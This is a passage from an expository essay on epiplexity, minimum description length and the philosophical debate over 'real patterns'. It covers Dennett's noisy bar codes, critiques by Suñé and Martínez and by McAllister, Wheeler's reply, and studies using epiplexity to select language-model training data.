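Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, applies the idea to markets and argues that the measure's dependence on the observer is an advantage. The same prices may be noise to one investor but contain a usable pattern for another with more computing power or different data. *Financial Epiplexity* also treats epiplexity as dependent on the task and on how the data are represented, and it need not grow with computation. If an investor receives a simulator's code along with its output, the output's epiplexity can fall sharply because the investor no longer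 has to discover how the simulator works.

The answer to whether some data contain a regularity is therefore less absolute than Kolmogorov's, but it isn't arbitrary. $S_T$ and $H_T$ have definite values once we fix the source, the time limit and the programming language, even if nobody can compute them exactly.

### Structure and usefulness

A network may learn a great deal from data with high epiplexity without learning anything relevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect that data with more structure will often teach a network more that it can reuse. As early evidence, they reanalyzed an existing method that favors training text on which the loss is falling fast. The method had improved language models on other tasks, and they found that it had chosen text with higher epiplexity, although nobody had designed it to.

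In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues still called the hypothesis "largely untested". To test it, they trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text, such as scientific papers and computer code. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven other tasks, which is suggestive at best with only five data points ($p = 0.05$).

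They also built a method that repeatedly selects the text expected to add the most epiplexity. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the earlier method and 42.2% with no selection. For models about a tenth of that size, the new and earlier methods performed about equally. The gains are small, and the method maximizes only a proxy for epiplexity. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that direct training requires a signal that takes little compute for each batch of data, and that the usual ways of estimating epiplexity don't naturally provide one.

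Su and colleagues then trained one language model to write practice text for another. They rewarded the writer according to how much each new batch reduced the learner's loss on all the text written so far. When they instead rewarded text that was easy to predict, the writer became highly repetitive. When they measured the learner's progress only on the current batch, the text drifted toward noise. The epiplexity reward avoided both problems, consistent with epiplexity being low for both repetition and noise. On a standard set of language tasks, learners trained on this text scored 76.7 on average, against 76.0 for text from a writer without this training. The researchers call these results preliminary because the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between runs.

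*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested the idea on 26 computer programs that generate artificial training data. Networks first trained on data with more epiplexity generally predicted ordinary text better after further training. The rank correlation between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was −0.64. The unpredictability of the artificial data had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity was less reliable for choosing between similar programs. Some of the programs came from searches that improved them over several rounds. In two out of three searches, an earlier program had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to better predictions.

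## Is a pattern that compresses data a real feature of the world?

A pattern can shorten a description, and even teach an observer something useful, without existing apart from the observer. Philosophers faced this problem in a debate about beliefs. We can predict that someone will duck when we throw a brick at them by assuming that they see it and want to avoid it, but nobody could make that prediction by tracing light and nerve signals. Some philosophers conclude that beliefs and desires are real states of the brain, while others think they don't exist.

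In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) looked for a middle position on whether beliefs are real. He took beliefs to be patterns in behavior, and proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than the bit map, which lists the data item by item. The description only has to exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

### Bar codes with noise

Dennett's example is six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on across each row, which made five black bars. It also flipped some dots at random, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst, where the bars disappear.

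One way to describe such a picture is to state the pattern and then give the number of every dot that breaks it. Each number takes 9.8 bits, so this method already costs about as much as the bit map when 10% of the dots are exceptions. A better code gives short codewords to dots that fit the pattern and long ones to dots that don't. If a fraction $p$ are exceptions, it takes $H(p)$ bits per dot, where $H$ is the entropy of a biased coin:

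| Exceptions | Bits to number them all | Better code, bits per dot | Better code, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 0.08 | 73 |
| 10% | 883 | 0.47 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,208 | 0.81 | 730 |
| 33% | 2,915 | 0.91 | 823 |
| 50% | 4,416 | 1.00 | 900 |

The bit map takes 900 bits. Suppose it takes 45 bits to state the bars and the noise level. The picture with 33% noise then passes Dennett's test by only 32 bits, and at about 37% noise, describing the pattern no longer saves any bits. A larger picture can have more noise and still pass. At 45% noise, the bars save only 0.007 bits per dot, so it takes more than 6,000 dots to offset the 45 bits.

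Dennett denies that the pattern is still there in the picture with 50% noise, even though the program used bars to make it, because he thinks an "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction. His test therefore applies to the data and not to the process that produced them.

He also considers passing the test easily by naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter. But a general system needs a name for every possible picture, and by the counting argument, most names would be about as long as the bit map.

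### Two patterns in the same dots

Several patterns can compress the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones sees the bars and accepts a high error rate, while Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones calls noise and makes errors only 5% of the time. Both can get rich by betting on the next dot. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that an illusion wouldn't make money, and that his pattern is so easy to calculate that he has time to place more bets.

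At even odds, someone with error rate $p$ who always stakes the best fraction of their money can expect to double it about once every $1/(1-H(p))$ bets. That is once every 12 bets for Jones, with 33% errors, and once every 1.4 bets for Brown, with 5% errors. Jones therefore has to place more than eight bets for each of Brown's to keep up.

Dennett sees no need to declare either Brown or Jones wrong. The two-part rule does choose between them, because it selects the shortest total description, not just any description shorter than the bit map. Jones's description takes 868 bits. Brown's takes 258 for the dots, so it is shorter overall if Brown can state the pattern in fewer than 610. This comparison ignores the effort of calculating, which is Jones's whole defense but matters only to an observer with limited computing time.

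### Models without a true source

Rissanen thought there were only models and data, with no true distribution behind them. He would agree with Dennett about the picture with 50% noise, because no bars are left in the data for a model to describe. But he saw no further question of whether a useful hypothesis is true.

Dennett goes further because he thinks successful prediction needs an explanation. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately. Dennett observes that although people have become rich by selling astrology's elaborate system of patterns, no one has done so by betting on it.

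Dennett doesn't require a real pattern to match the mechanism that produced it. He made a set of pictures by scattering black dots around five evenly spaced centers, then repeatedly letting small groups of neighboring dots take the color of their majority. Sharp edges appeared, although the process had no rule for printing ten dots at a time. Dennett argues that it can be reasonable to describe the result as a bar code even when the evidence points to this other process. He calls his position "mild realism" and leaves it to others to decide whether it counts as realism.

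### Excluding redundant patterns

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to limit how many patterns count as real. They require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that we can use it to calculate unobserved cases. It must also help encode some data more economically than the bit map, and there must be no simpler real pattern from which we can calculate all of those data. They measure economy by logical depth, which is based on running time rather than length.

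Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, restate the definition using Kolmogorov complexity and show that it lets in patterns it should exclude. They imagine a data set $D$ made of two copies of a random 600-megabyte string $A$. The first third of $A$ is a real pattern in $D$, because it occurs twice. They then add 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to that third. The padded string still carries information about $D$, and nothing under 600 megabytes is enough to reproduce $D$, so the padded string also counts as real.

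They propose a different test. A pattern $Q$ is dispensable for $D$ if there is another pattern $P$ such that

$$K(D\mid P,Q) = K(D\mid P) \quad\text{and}\quad K(P) < K(Q).$$

In other words, $P$ is simpler than $Q$ and already provides everything $Q$ can contribute to describing $D$. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set and isn't dispensable for describing that data set. This definition rules out the padded string, but any long stretch of $A$ still passes, so a huge number of overlapping patterns remain. Suñé and Martínez concede that any random string is a real pattern in a data set made of two copies of it. They therefore want to admit only data from actual research, but they don't define what qualifies.

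They don't think two-part codes can do this. In their example, the simplest hypothesis that gives a shortest description is that the second half of $D$ repeats the first. The contents of $A$ then count as noise, although a scientist might well want to study them. Geneticists study such patterns. In the worm *C. elegans*, clusters of the DNA bases A and T recur about every ten bases and help certain genes stay active. The interval of ten and the particular bases may be partly accidental.

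Their other reason is that a two-part code describes all the structure in the data together, whereas scientists usually study one pattern at a time. This is less of a problem if the hypothesis is a list of patterns, as in Krimp. But entirely different lists gave Krimp almost the same total code length. A short total is therefore better evidence that the data have structure than that each listed pattern is a separate feature of the world.

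Dennett treats a theory about beliefs as a compressed description of fine-grained physical behavior. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse argues that the practice of data science complicates this link between high-level models and compression, and undermines the usual case for real patterns. One difficulty is that a prediction like "she will duck" leaves out nearly all the physical detail, so it isn't the full description that MDL requires.

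Millhouse has also proposed judging how real a pattern is likely to be by measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. A well-founded interpretation needs only a short program. With a large enough table of correspondences, we could read a game of chess into the movements of a cloud, but the table would have to contain the game. Millhouse's example of a spurious pattern, given in a Santa Fe Institute research brief, comes from researchers who scanned the brain of a dead salmon.

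David Wallace (2024), a philosopher of physics, applies Dennett's idea of real patterns to theories that describe the same matter differently at different scales, for example as particles and as a continuous substance. He concludes that the idea explains only part of how such theories fit together. To explain the rest, he relies on the view that mathematical structure is more fundamental than any list of what exists.

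### Many patterns at different noise levels

The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define the effective complexity of an object as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities, leaving out features that count as random or incidental. For Dennett's picture with 25% noise, the effective complexity would include the 45 bits that describe the bars and the noise level, but not the 730 bits that describe the individual dots.

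The philosopher of science James McAllister objects that a data set has no single effective complexity, because people with different interests count different parts of it as regular. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that we can write any data set as the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder. His example is sea level. The Earth's rotation raises the sea surface by about 20 kilometers at the equator compared with the poles. Uneven gravity makes the sea about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds produce much smaller differences. An oceanographer can study any of these patterns and treat the rest as noise.

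Minimizing the total length answers part of this objection, because most possible divisions into pattern and noise make the description longer. If we take a random arrangement of 900 dots and call it the pattern in one of Dennett's pictures, we need 900 bits to state the pattern and about 900 more to correct it.

One hypothesis can include all the patterns in the sea-level data, so we don't have to choose between them. If we record heights to the nearest centimeter, a range of 20 kilometers takes 21 bits per measurement. Subtracting the effect of rotation leaves a range of about 150 meters, which takes 14 bits. If also subtracting the effect of gravity leaves a range of 2 meters, each measurement takes 8 bits. With a million measurements, a gravity map that takes a million bits to state still saves about 5 million bits overall. The two-part rule adds detail to the hypothesis only as long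 as this shortens the total description, so it selects one noise level.

That level depends on the model class, the language and the amount of data, so it isn't a property of the data alone. If any program can serve as the hypothesis, the structure it identifies may be information about halting programs, unrelated to the sea. Someone who studies only the Earth's rotation has a good reason to stop at the first pattern. Kolmogorov's structure function represents all these stages better than a single number, because it shows how much noise is left at each level of complexity.

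McAllister also denies that compression shows which patterns have causes of their own. One cause might produce pattern $P$ while other causes produce the remaining variation. We could then choose those other causes so that a different pattern $Q$ compresses the data best, although no single cause produces $Q$. For example, the other causes could flip exactly the dots needed to turn the bars into a checkerboard.

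But then the dots do form a checkerboard, and the causes together did produce it. The example also requires someone to arrange the noise. If the noise is random, the no-hypercompression inequality implies that a rival code is very unlikely to beat the code for the true source by many bits. So McAllister is right that the best description needn't separate the causes, but he hasn't shown that compression gives no evidence about how the data arose.

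He concludes that all patterns are real, because every component of the data must have a cause in the world. One of his examples is a set of star spectra in which astronomers had ignored the lines caused by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. The example shows that what one researcher treats as noise may contain a pattern that another can use. But it doesn't show that an arbitrary string is a pattern, since the ozone lines recur from one spectrum to the next and would shorten the description of the whole collection.

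### Are empirical data random?

An earlier claim by McAllister would make Dennett's criterion useless in science. McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, argues that real data sets can't be compressed at all, because each measurement depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern. He thinks scientific laws describe patterns that appear in the data with some noise, and that the laws don't compress the data.

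Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, defends the opposite view. If someone compressed a complete record of the universe as far as it would go, the algorithms used to do so would, in Wheeler's account, be the laws of nature. He reviews McAllister's arguments, including one about Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The formula matched Balmer's measurements to within one part in 40,000. McAllister calls this match impressive but argues that the formula doesn't compress the measurements, because it doesn't reproduce them exactly.

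A two-part code can save bits even when the pattern doesn't match the data exactly. Someone who records the wavelengths more precisely must still write out the last digits, but the formula supplies roughly the first 14 bits of each one. Disturbances make only part of the data incompressible. Likewise, the picture with 25% noise still takes 19% fewer bits per dot than the bit map.

McAllister's statistical arguments face a similar problem. In many collections of measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. A code that uses these frequencies saves about 0.3 bits per measurement. McAllister suspects that the imbalance comes from the units scientists choose. Wheeler replies that the claim was about raw data, so we can't change the units first.

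McAllister also argues that correlations between measurements can depend on where we put the zero. The values 999, 1,000 and 1,001 look closely related, but moving the zero to 1,000 turns them into −1, 0 and 1, which don't. Yet anyone who moves the zero has to state the shift as part of the hypothesis, and stating it once shortens the description of every measurement that follows.

In 2005 Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe answered that researchers compress real data all the time. They cited dozens, if not hundreds, of applications of minimum message length, in subjects from protein structure to wildfire prediction, and called each one "a specific counterexample to McAllister's conjecture". Suñé and Martínez add that ordinary software compresses photographs and sound recordings without losing any information.

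McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, replied that this isn't algorithmic compression, because the message still has an entry for every data point. According to Wheeler, he also argued that infinite data would need an infinite message, so nothing would be saved. Wheeler answers that the universe may well be finite. Even an endless picture with 10% noise would take 0.47 bits per dot instead of 1. A finite data set isn't algorithmically random if the message and its decoder together are shorter than the data, whatever form the message takes.

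### What belongs to the data and what to the describer

Once we fix a language, whether a description shorter than the bit map exists is a fact about the data, even if some observers don't notice the pattern. Dennett points out that hardly anyone will see the pattern in a noisy bar code if we write each group of four dots as one symbol, although a short program can restore the picture. The describer also chooses the language, and an odd language can favor hypotheses like "all emeralds are grue".

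How much of the data to describe also depends on the observer's interests. A person may want to copy every dot, as MDL requires, to record only that the picture is a bar code with 25% noise, or to ignore the noise altogether. Dennett thinks the last two are often more useful.

Sometimes a pattern is worth using only because it saves an observer who is short of time. Dennett describes a computer built inside Conway's Game of Life. If the computer plays chess, an observer who knows chess can guess the next move in moments, while calculating it from the automaton's rule would mean updating trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times. But the automaton's starting configuration and rule already describe every later state exactly, in a fixed number of bits, so treating the computer as a chess player doesn't shorten the description.

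Dennett also thinks two people could interpret someone's beliefs differently, predict that person's behavior equally well over the long run, and still disagree about what the person would do in a life-or-death decision. Even if one of them gets that decision right, the other may do better on other predictions, and Dennett sees no deeper fact that would settle which beliefs the person really had. For this to happen, the two interpretations must keep giving equally short descriptions of the behavior as data accumulates. More data usually breaks such a tie, but not when both hypotheses are equally wrong, as when the data comes from a fair coin and the hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8.
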